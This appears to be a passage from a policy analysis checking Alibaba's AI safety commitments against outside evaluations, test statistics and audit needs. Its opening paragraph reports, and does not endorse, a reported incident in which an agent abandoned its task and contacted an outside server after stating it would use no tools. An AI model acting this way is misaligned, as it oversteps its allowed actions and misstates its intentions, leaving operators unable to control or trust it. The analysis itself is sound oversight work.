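The incident is most relevant to commitment VI, in which Alibaba promised to research "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. That research should cover cases like this one, in which an agent abandoned its task and contacted an outside server after writing that it wouldn't use any tools. The incident doesn't break the commitment, because Alibaba promised only to study the problem. Alibaba could easily show that it was doing the research by publicly explaining what happened.

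Whether Alibaba met commitment II depends on whether its testers should have caught the behaviour before release, and they could reasonably have missed it. If something happens once in 100,000 calls, a tester needs about 300,000 calls to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With 10,000 calls, the chance is less than 10 percent.

Commitment V has also become relevant since Cohere published its report, because Alibaba now knows of a possible risk to people who run the model as an agent. Even if Alibaba disputes Cohere's interpretation, it could add a warning to the model's documentation and advise these users to block outgoing connections.

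### How the findings fit Alibaba's account

None of these findings directly contradicts what Alibaba has disclosed. The company's claim that Qwen models passed a national safety certification is compatible with CAICT's ratings, because the national standard probably covers mostly other risks. Alibaba's own low scores for secure code also suggest code is a weak point, though they measure a different skill.

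The findings are harder to reconcile with a vice president's assurance in December 2024 that Alibaba had fully deployed measures to make its large models more controllable. Seven months later, CAICT rated most of the Qwen models it tested a medium or high risk. Cohere's report also casts doubt on the assurance, but much less, because it describes one failure in a very large number of calls.

Alibaba's most specific safety claims remain unchecked. CAICT's ratings, SemiAnalysis's count and Cohere's test all came before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026, so they can't show whether filtering the training data worked or whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's low grades for Alibaba don't show this either, and they add little to SemiAnalysis's count because both depend heavily on what companies publish.

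A real audit would need Alibaba's internal records. For commitment II, the auditor would list every model and update since December 2024 and check when the red team tested each one, what it found and what Alibaba changed before release. For commitment V, the auditor would compare the risks in those records with what Alibaba told its users. CAICT may have some of this material from its requests to signatories in early 2025, but it has not published any such comparison. Chinese regulators may not have the material either. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.
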